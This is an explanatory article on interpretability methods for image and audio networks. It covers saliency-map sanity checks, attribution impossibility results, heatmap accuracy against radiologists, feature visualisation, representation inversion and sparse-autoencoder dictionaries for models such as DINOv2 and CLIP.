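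Plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced different maps when the network's weights changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map regardless of the weights. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted parts of the picture that seemed plausible. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training.

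Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, the picture stays visible even when the gradients mean little.

The results of these checks depend partly on the pictures. If a photograph contains a single object, a map that only traces edges will highlight that object whatever the network's weights are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing still proves little, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and rank the importance of the regions wrongly.

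Deletion and insertion tests check how well a heatmap ranks pixels by importance. In a deletion test, the computer removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and records the score along the way. The faster the score falls, the better the heatmap. In an insertion test, it starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. Both tests share the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in masking. The score may fall only because the network has never seen such damaged pictures. The tests also tend to favour methods like RISE that compute their attributions by masking.

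One way to avoid this problem is to remove the pixels from the training images too and retrain the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes a 2019 benchmark of this kind in which many popular methods did no better than random. But the retrained network is a different one and may have learned to use whatever was left.

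Nishankar and colleagues used a test similar to the deletion test. In each image they altered 20 sets of 224 pixels, one set at a time, and correlated the change in output with the attributions of the altered pixels. A perfect heatmap would score 1. The average scores across all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, with no statistically significant difference between the methods. Scores for single images varied by about 0.23 around these averages, as expected by chance when correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. The low scores may be due more to the test than to the heatmaps, since 224 pixels are less than half a per cent of the picture and altering them may barely affect the output.

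### What no attribution can guarantee

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered whether someone could use an input's attribution alone to predict how the output would respond to a small change in that input. The functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 4*x* − 3*x*² both equal 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so any method with the completeness property must give *x* an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising *x* slightly above 1 increases *f* and decreases *g*.

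Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. If the possible models are about as varied as ordinary neural networks, someone using only these attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. Completeness ties the attribution to the distant baseline, but the question is about what happens close to the actual input. For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers it correctly.

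The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used attributions to predict, for example, whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the output. On images, every method they tried, including plain gradients, performed about as well as guessing. This is a severe test, because it concerns single pixels and people read heatmaps by region. Still, they sensibly recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then changing the relevant part of the input and running the model again. Researchers confirmed the role of the source tag in the horse pictures this way.

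When two inputs carry almost the same information, the random numbers used in training can determine which one a network relies on. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that a ranking of inputs that is true to each network will then sometimes reverse after retraining. The only way to keep the ranking stable is to average over many networks and report the two inputs as tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their evidence comes mostly from tables, not images, but two marks that always appear together on a hospital's X-rays would create the same problem.

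### Heatmaps against radiologists

Radiologists can mark where a finding is on a chest X-ray, so their marks can be used to test heatmaps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heatmap methods this way. Two radiologists outlined the findings as the reference, and three others marked the same images for comparison. All seven methods located the findings less accurately than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and did better when the network was more confident.

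Grad-CAM still locates findings on chest radiographs much less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that, for 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's highest point lay inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for a CNN and 38.1% for a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it lay inside the outline 88.8% of the time. On images from two Vietnamese hospitals, the networks' rates were only 32.7% and 22.4%, respectively.

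Success varied a lot between findings. At the NIH, the highest point of the CNN's heatmap fell in the marked area for about half of all findings, but for 96% of enlarged hearts. However, the heart is in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map that always highlighted the middle of the chest would also do well. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares heatmaps with a baseline that uses position alone, and the heatmaps beat it for only a minority of findings.

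When a heatmap misses the area radiologists marked, it may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. If a pneumonia network relies on the metal letters, a faithful heatmap will highlight them and score zero for localisation. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures the network and the heatmap method together. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't test whether heatmaps are faithful or whether they help radiologists.

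### Newer and larger networks

Most of what researchers know about heatmaps comes from CNNs. To see whether it holds for other networks, Nishankar and colleagues applied their 13 methods to one CNN and seven networks with some form of attention, using the same 1,000 photographs. The table gives the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the object. EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which needs less computation because it avoids comparing every pair of tokens.

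| Method | ResNet-50 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 (plain transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Random pixel | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM, the best or nearly the best method on most of the networks, did worse than a randomly chosen pixel on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues found that this network's final activations are unusually even across the image, so the highest point can be almost anywhere. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, fails even on the plain transformer. It computes its weights by dividing by a quantity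 that can approach zero when attention connects every patch to every other.

The high scores overstate the methods' accuracy, because a box around the main object usually fills much of the picture. When the researchers instead measured the share of the heatmap's total within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60 on any network, compared with 0.18 for a random map. Small objects are especially hard to locate. In Schneider's study, which used text prompts to find objects in paintings, the best method located 66% of large objects in one collection but only 9% of small ones, even under a lenient standard of overlap.

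Larger networks often classify better, but their heatmaps are not consistently better localised. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 models with 7 million to 303 million parameters on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. The largest model in its family gave the best-localised heatmaps in only 11 of 90 comparisons of model size. A smaller model was at least as good in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48.

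The scores are also low in absolute terms. One of the study's measures takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the marked region contains and counts the share that fall inside it. A random map would score about the region's share of the image, which is 30% for the pets and 1.4% for X-rays with a collapsed lung. The actual scores were 29% to 46% for the pets and 1% to 3% for the collapsed lungs, although the best networks detected collapsed lungs fairly well. The study gives no reason to expect better heatmaps from larger models, but with so many results close to chance, any real improvement would be hard to detect.

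Elangovan and Ting tested the stability of heatmaps from three CNNs trained to classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the last phase of training, using only images that all three had classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3's heatmaps were the most stable, with an average overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's were the most stable, with 0.69 against 0.64. They conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method, and that nobody should call a model's explanations stable on the evidence of one method.

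The reversal is less complete than they suggest, since ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. But other results support their conclusion. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much heatmaps change when the input changes slightly. On the plain transformer, the average change was 0.09 for attention rollout and 17.2 for Grad-CAM++, although a few extreme images inflate the second figure. On the CNN, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since attention rollout is stable but locates objects poorly.

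### Where, but not what

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence was. If it highlights the region around a cyclist, the network may have responded to the wheel, the helmet, the colour of the jacket or the texture of the road behind. In the Tempe crash, a heatmap could have highlighted the same spot each time Uber's software reclassified Elaine Herzberg.

Knowing which part of an image counted is enough to spot a shortcut that is separate from the object, like the tag in the corner of the horse pictures or the metal letters on the X-rays. It is much less useful when the shortcut lies on the object itself or spreads across the whole image, as a scanner's characteristic contrast does. The heatmap may then cover the lungs, and a radiologist may conclude that the network has found the disease.

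### Sound and lidar

When a heatmap marks part of a photograph, people can recognise what is there, such as a cyclist, but they usually cannot do this with sound. Many audio networks work on a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. Any image method can produce a heatmap for it. But if the heatmap marks a patch at 1,400 hertz between 2.0 and 2.3 seconds, few people could tell whether the patch is part of a siren or a car horn.

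Spectrograms also lack the compact objects of photographs. A siren with a basic pitch of 700 hertz also sounds at 1,400, 2,100 and so on, so it appears as several separate stripes. The van hides whatever is behind it, but sounds add up, so a single point on the spectrogram can contain both the siren and the horn.

Engineers can turn the explanation back into sound. They multiply the spectrogram by the heatmap, so that only the high-scoring parts remain, and convert the result into a recording. A spectrogram normally leaves out the exact timing of the waves, or phase, but engineers can take this from the original recording. If the network detected a siren and the listener hears a horn, something is wrong. Engineers can also run the filtered recording through the network as a kind of insertion test, in which the siren score should stay high. The recording can still mislead listeners, because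 filtering adds artefacts and people are good at recognising a familiar sound from fragments that may not have been enough for the network.

Lidar data are a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and usually the strength of the reflection. The gradient for a point's height shows how the output would change if the point moved up slightly, not whether the point's presence mattered. Lidar also has no obvious equivalent of a black image to use as a baseline, since setting all coordinates to zero would put every point inside the sensor. Removing points works better because real lidar often misses reflections, so a cloud with some gaps is a less unusual input for the network than a photograph with a grey square.

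The natural display is the point cloud itself, coloured by attribution, which the viewer has to rotate to see from all sides. It cannot show the influence of empty areas, because they have no points to colour. A van, for example, blocks the laser and leaves an empty shadow behind it, which a network can learn to use as evidence of the van.

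## What does a unit inside the network respond to?

Engineers can investigate what the network detected in a highlighted region by picking a unit that was active there and studying which images activate it. For example, a unit that was strongly active over the bicycle in the street photograph may respond to wheels, to spokes or to anything round. To find out which, engineers usually use images that they look up in a dataset, compute from scratch or produce with an image generator. In a CNN, researchers often treat a whole filter as a single unit and average the activations in its map.

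### Looking up images

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, record the unit's activation for each one and display the photographs with the highest activations, say the top nine. If all nine contain bicycle wheels, the engineer labels the unit "wheel". Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed about 71 minutes to search ImageNet for one feature of DINOv3. In practice the time per unit is much shorter, because a single pass through the dataset can record the activations of every unit.

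But wheels usually stand on a road, so the nine photographs will probably also contain tarmac, and the engineer cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to wheels or tarmac. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives this as a reason to synthesise images instead. If the computer builds a picture solely to activate the unit, tarmac should appear only if it raises the activation.

### Synthesising an image

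The computer starts with random noise and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the unit's activation *a* for every pixel value. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this a few hundred times:

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *η* is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and the resulting image is called a feature visualisation.

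Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise that activates the unit strongly. Nearly all possible combinations of 150,528 pixel values look like static, and training never shaped the network's response to such images. Tiny changes to many pixel values can also add up to a large change in activation. If a unit simply computed a weighted sum with weights of about 0.01, shifting every pixel value by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the activation by about 15 (150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01), although a person would barely see the difference. *Feature Visualization* attributes the noise partly to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

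Researchers therefore add a regulariser *R*, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and search for the image that maximises

*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for *R* is the total difference between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses noise, but it also suppresses edges, which the unit may need. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

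A single synthetic image can mislead about what a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the image for one unit of InceptionV1 contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers synthesised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur was the common element. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, broadly confirmed this.

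These techniques worked on older CNNs but not on larger, newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that images synthesised for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The magnitudes determine the amount of coarse and fine detail, and the phases determine where shapes and edges appear. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over natural photographs and applies gradient ascent only to the phases, so fine-grained noise cannot build up. The result may still not look natural, since an image with natural magnitudes and random phases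 looks like mottled fog.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on 174 people. Participants saw the same photograph twice, with a different part hidden each time, and judged which version would activate a given output unit more. Those who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*. The latter group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no images. Units of the vision transformer were harder to predict than those of the two CNNs.

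Natural appearance trades off against activation. MACO also crops the image at random and adds a little noise at each step. When Fel and colleagues removed both, the activation rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. They point out that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant.

### Steering an image generator

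A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise, it removes a little at a time until it has produced a new, realistic image. *DEXTER* (2025) steers such a model through its text prompt. The diffusion model makes an image from the prompt, the network under study processes the image, and the gradient of the unit's activation is passed back through the network and the diffusion model to adjust the prompt.

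DEXTER only works for things that a prompt can describe, and many units may respond to a curve or a sheen that has no name. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on a feature of DINOv3, the best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. At each step of noise removal, it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that estimate and adjusts the image slightly to increase the activation.

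A generator makes synthesized images more realistic, but it also makes it hard to tell which parts of an image came from the network under study and which came from the generator. If a feature responds to spokes, the generator will probably draw a whole bicycle on a road, since spokes rarely occur alone in its training images. The image then contains irrelevant context, such as the road, that synthesis was supposed to remove.

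### Choosing which images to show

Zhou and colleagues compare these methods by asking which images each one shows and how often. In their analysis, retrieval keeps every natural image that activates the unit above some threshold. Many of these images lie just above the threshold, so moving it slightly can change much of the selection. Optimisation searches for the single image with the highest score. In a space with so many dimensions, this image can be unlike any natural one, and its appearance depends partly on the regulariser.

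They propose to choose images with probability

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is how probable the image *x* is among natural images and *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation for it. The exponential function, exp, turns the activation into a positive factor that grows quickly. The number *β* sets how strongly the activation counts, and at zero the formula simply gives ordinary images. The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Among all ways of choosing images that reach the same average activation, this one stays closest to the natural distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

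Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 for images with a tennis ball, 1 for images of tennis courts without a ball, and 0 for all other images. The table compares the formula with a threshold.

| Image | Natural share | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 1% | 15% | 72% | 10% | 100% |
| Court without a ball | 9% | 18% | 12% | 90% | 0% |
| Anything else | 90% | 67% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

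Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 removes every empty court. With the formula, the shares change gradually. For example, raising *β* from 2 to 2.1 increases the share of balls from 72% to 77%. In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues raised the target for average activation slightly and found that the selection by threshold changed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the selection by formula. The analysis fits real retrieval less well when engineers look at only the top few images, because those images are at the extreme end and not near a threshold.

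EnergyDPS approximates the formula, using the diffusion model in place of *p*. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 features extracted from a convolutional version of DINOv3 with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Without being told which method had produced the images, four people and two AI models described what each set of four images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people's average rating was about 2.9 for EnergyDPS and about 2 or slightly less for both MACO and DiffExplainer, another method that works through prompts. Descriptions of the EnergyDPS images also agreed most closely. When GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for single units instead of extracted features, the average was only 2.2.

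The ratings support the method less firmly than these averages suggest. One of the four people rated MACO almost as high as EnergyDPS (2.77 against 2.90), while another gave MACO 1.02. Zhou and colleagues describe their version of MACO as optimising pixels directly, although the original optimises phases, so the comparison may be unfair to MACO. The raters also never scored retrieved photographs, the alternative that needs the least computation. They judged only how clear the common element was, so a generator that adds the same plausible object to all four images would score well even if the feature did not respond to that object.

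The choice of generator also affects the results. With a diffusion model trained only on faces, one of the two automatic scores for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the other barely changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a generator of natural images can miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

### Reconstructing an image from all the activations

One unit is only a small part of what the network encodes about the street photograph. Representation inversion starts from a whole layer's activations and looks for an image that reproduces them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by gradient descent from random noise, minimising

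‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*₀)‖² + *λR*(*x*)

Here *x*₀ is the original photograph, Φ gives the activations for an image, and the first term is the squared distance between the two sets of activations. *R* is again a penalty for unnatural images.

Images reconstructed from the convolutional layers of an early CNN were blurred but faithful copies of the original photograph. Those reconstructed from the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers, were fragmentary. For a photograph of a flamingo, they showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Since these images produce nearly the same activations as the original, the last layer evidently retains little about how many flamingos there are or where they stand.

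Later researchers trained a second network to do the reconstruction in one pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough outlines even from the probabilities a classifier assigned to its labels. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, used reconstruction to compare two relatives of CLIP with the same architecture. They got better images from SigLIP2 than from SigLIP. SigLIP is trained only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 is also trained on tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts. They also found that applying one fixed matrix to every patch vector swapped red and blue in the reconstruction, so colour in these networks corresponds to directions in activation space.

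A natural-looking reconstruction can misrepresent what the network encodes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty *R*, the average error for the last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones. The natural appearance of the other reconstructions therefore came partly from the penalty. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues dropped the requirement to look natural and matched the activations as closely as they could. They asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For the last stages of ten vision networks, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise, yet the networks gave the images the same labels as the originals. The same happened with two speech networks, for which people could no longer recognise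 the words.

A diffusion model makes the reconstruction look realistic almost regardless of what the network encodes. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained one to produce images from the last spatial layer of three classifiers, then ran the classifiers on the results. The top label matched that of the original image in 63% to 81% of cases, depending on the classifier, but the similarity between the original's activations and the reconstruction's was only 0.40 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. If such a reconstruction of the street photograph contains a cyclist in a red jacket, the jacket may therefore come from either the network's encoding or the diffusion model.

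Even when the information is present, later layers may not use it. For example, the colour of the jacket may be recoverable from the activations but have no effect on the braking. Inversion gives firmer evidence about what a layer has lost. If two visibly different pictures produce the same activations in a layer, and everything after it depends on that layer alone, the rest of the network cannot distinguish them.

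### Do the pictures help people predict the unit?

For several years, researchers judged feature visualisations mostly by eye. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use these visualisations to predict activations inside InceptionV1. Each participant saw nine reference images that activated a filter strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and had to choose which was which. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or natural photographs from the dataset.

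The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones, and their correct answers were on average 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%, respectively. People who knew CNNs well did no better than those who did not.

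The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had meant the natural photographs as a simple baseline. Natural reference images may have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. They reply that people want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is a fair answer if the network will only process photographs.

The experiment tested one visualisation method on a CNN from the mid-2010s, years before MACO and EnergyDPS. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found that people can beat chance in this kind of test even when uninformative images replace the strongly activating ones. Participants in that study saw a MACO image together with nine retrieved photographs and their heatmaps.

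### Strong activations and ordinary ones

A synthetic image may activate a unit by a different route through the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) using the output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known label. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate many of the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for synthetic images and photographs of the same class were about as different as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, while barely changing how it processes ordinary photographs.

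They then asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable. Suppose an engineer knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Can she predict its activation for another input? Consider two units with inputs between 0 and 1:

*f* = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

*g* = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂

The functions *f* and *g* both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. The engineer cannot tell from the visualisations whether the activation at (1, 0) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

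Geirhos and colleagues proved that seeing the synthetic images that activate a unit most and least does not guarantee that a viewer can predict its activation for other images. This holds for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. Full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. A viewer who knows that the activation changes slowly enough with the input can at least tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These are worst cases, and Borowski's participants predicted activations from synthetic images much better than chance, though they only had to tell very high activations from very low ones. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs from the dataset as well.

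Retrieved photographs have the same limitation if they all come from the top of the unit's activation range. The top nine of ImageNet's 1.3 million images may have little in common with those that activate the unit moderately. Zhou and colleagues found such a feature in DINOv3. Generated images that activated it strongly always showed a clearly visible tennis ball, with varying backgrounds. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces with painted lines, often without any ball.

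An engineer who saw only the strongest examples would label this feature "tennis ball". If it were weakly active in the street photograph, she might look for a ball near the cyclist and conclude that the network had made a mistake, when the feature was responding to the markings on a green cycle lane. *Feature Visualization* notes that a dataset lets people look at examples from the whole range of activations. To interpret a weak activation, the engineer needs photographs that activate the feature about as weakly.

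## Which concepts has the network formed for itself?

An engineer who looks at photographs from the whole activation range of unit 55 in InceptionV1 will still find both cats and cars. More photographs do not help if the unit helps represent both. The alternative is to look for features spread over many units, but nobody knows their directions in advance, and there may be far more features than units.

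### How features share units

If a network represents more features than it has units, the features' directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. This is plausible for images, since a single patch of an image rarely contains a wheel, fur and a keyboard together.

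The smallest example has two units and three features. The features' directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ all have length 1 and lie 120° apart. If *d*₁ = (1, 0), the other two are (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each unit responds to more than one feature, so neither has a single meaning. To measure how active each feature is, the computer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). It then reconstructs the activation by multiplying each direction by its result and adding them up.

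| Activation | Dot products | After ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*d*₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2*d*₁ (exact) |
| 2*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | *d*₁ + *d*₂ (half strength) |
| 2*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + 2*d*₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A single active feature comes back exactly. When two are active, they interfere with each other. Each lowers the other's dot product by 1, so both come back at half their strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no method could recover them from the two units. Different weights for the dot products would not solve the problem, because weights that measure *d*₁ correctly when *d*₂ is also active give zero for it when *d*₃ is active instead. In 768 dimensions, the interference between any two features is much weaker, because two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04.

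A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions as well. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use the common TopK version, which works as follows:

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

Here *x* is an activation vector from the network, and *b* is a learned offset. The encoder *W*_enc computes one number per feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder *W*_dec contains one direction per feature, and these directions form the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the features that TopK kept to give the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the loss ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² over millions of vectors, while the original network stays fixed.

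The sparsity rule is needed because a dictionary with more directions than units can produce the same activation in many ways. In the example, 2*d*₁ equals 3*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃, but the first description needs only one feature. Older versions use ReLU instead of TopK and add a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) point out in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that this penalty also makes the remaining activations too small.

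The training uses no labels and yields numbered features. People then interpret these features from the images that activate them, which carries the same risks as interpreting single units.

### From clusters to dictionaries

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that several older methods solve the same problem under different constraints. All of them approximate a table of activations by the product of a table of strengths and a table of directions. ACE (2019) sorts image segments into clusters, so a segment showing a wheel on tarmac has to count as either wheel or tarmac. ICE (2021), in its principal component version, requires directions at right angles, so it cannot find more features than there are units. CRAFT (2023) allows no negative numbers, so it builds activations only by adding parts.

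Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better and are easier to train on very large datasets. With 2,000 features for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, a TopK autoencoder reproduced about 90% of the variation in the activations, compared with 67% for a method related to CRAFT's.

### What DINOv2 represents

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, with an average of eight active features per vector. They then trained linear models to perform three tasks from DINOv2's activations and calculated how much each feature contributed.

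One of the three most important features for classifying rabbits is active almost everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit. It depends on the rabbit rather than on grass or hutches, because it disappears when the researchers remove the rabbit. They call such features "Elsewhere" features and found them for foxes and cats too. The surrounding patches carry information about the rabbit, which attention can bring to them from anywhere in the image. A heatmap of where this feature is active would therefore wrongly suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

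The 50 features most important for separating objects from their background all follow outlines. The ones most important for estimating depth respond mainly to converging lines, shadows, or changes between fine and coarse texture. Hundreds of other features are active only in DINOv2's registers, which are extra vectors that belong to no patch, like the class token. These features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting, so a map of the patches doesn't show them.

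Some features are surprisingly specific. *Archetypal SAE* describes one, from a dictionary of 16,000 for DINOv2, that is active on barbers but not on their clients. Features in early layers can be just as specific, but in ways that no person would choose. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers 6,600 features that people annotated across the layers of DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. One early feature of the supervised model responds to L-shaped corners that fit inside a single patch, but not to those that cross the border between patches. "Corner" would therefore be a misleading label, even though every photograph that activates the feature contains a corner.

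### Features that several models share

To compare models directly, Thasarathan and colleagues trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same features. At each training step, one model's encoder converts its activations for an image into these features, and the three decoders use them to reconstruct the activations of all three models. Over a thousand features were active about equally often in each model, including features for the colour yellow, bolts and the open jaws of animals. Others, such as one for lines converging towards a vanishing point, were active only in DINOv2.

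The most important features also tended to be active in all three models at once. This is limited evidence that the models share a set of concepts, because the loss favours features that help to reconstruct every model. Separately trained dictionaries are a better check, and they overlapped only partly with the shared one. Thasarathan and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their dot product exceeded 0.5. By this measure, 38% of the shared features had a match in the supervised model's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions produced no matches.

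### Image features and text features in CLIP

CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so a feature could respond to a picture of a surfboard, the word "surfboard" or both. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,024 CLIP features by how strongly images and captions activated them. Most fell into the group that responded to both, including one feature for people exercising. Among the rest, one image feature responded to objects that were partly ocean blue, and one text feature responded to captions about happy couples.

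Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on CLIP and three other models and found that almost all the activation came from features that respond only to images or only to text. The two papers disagree largely because they define shared features differently. Yan and colleagues counted a feature as belonging to both images and text if its image share was within one standard deviation of the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of cases fall in that range, whatever is being measured. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked at the shares themselves, which clustered at the two extremes.

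Even these extremes are partly a product of the autoencoder. Suppose pictures of surfboards score 0.5 along a feature's direction, captions about them score 0.4, and only scores above 0.45 are among the *k* largest. The feature will then be active only for the pictures, although its direction hardly distinguishes them from the captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features of this kind. They also found image features that were regularly active alongside text features pointing in similar directions, so a single concept may be split across several dictionary entries.

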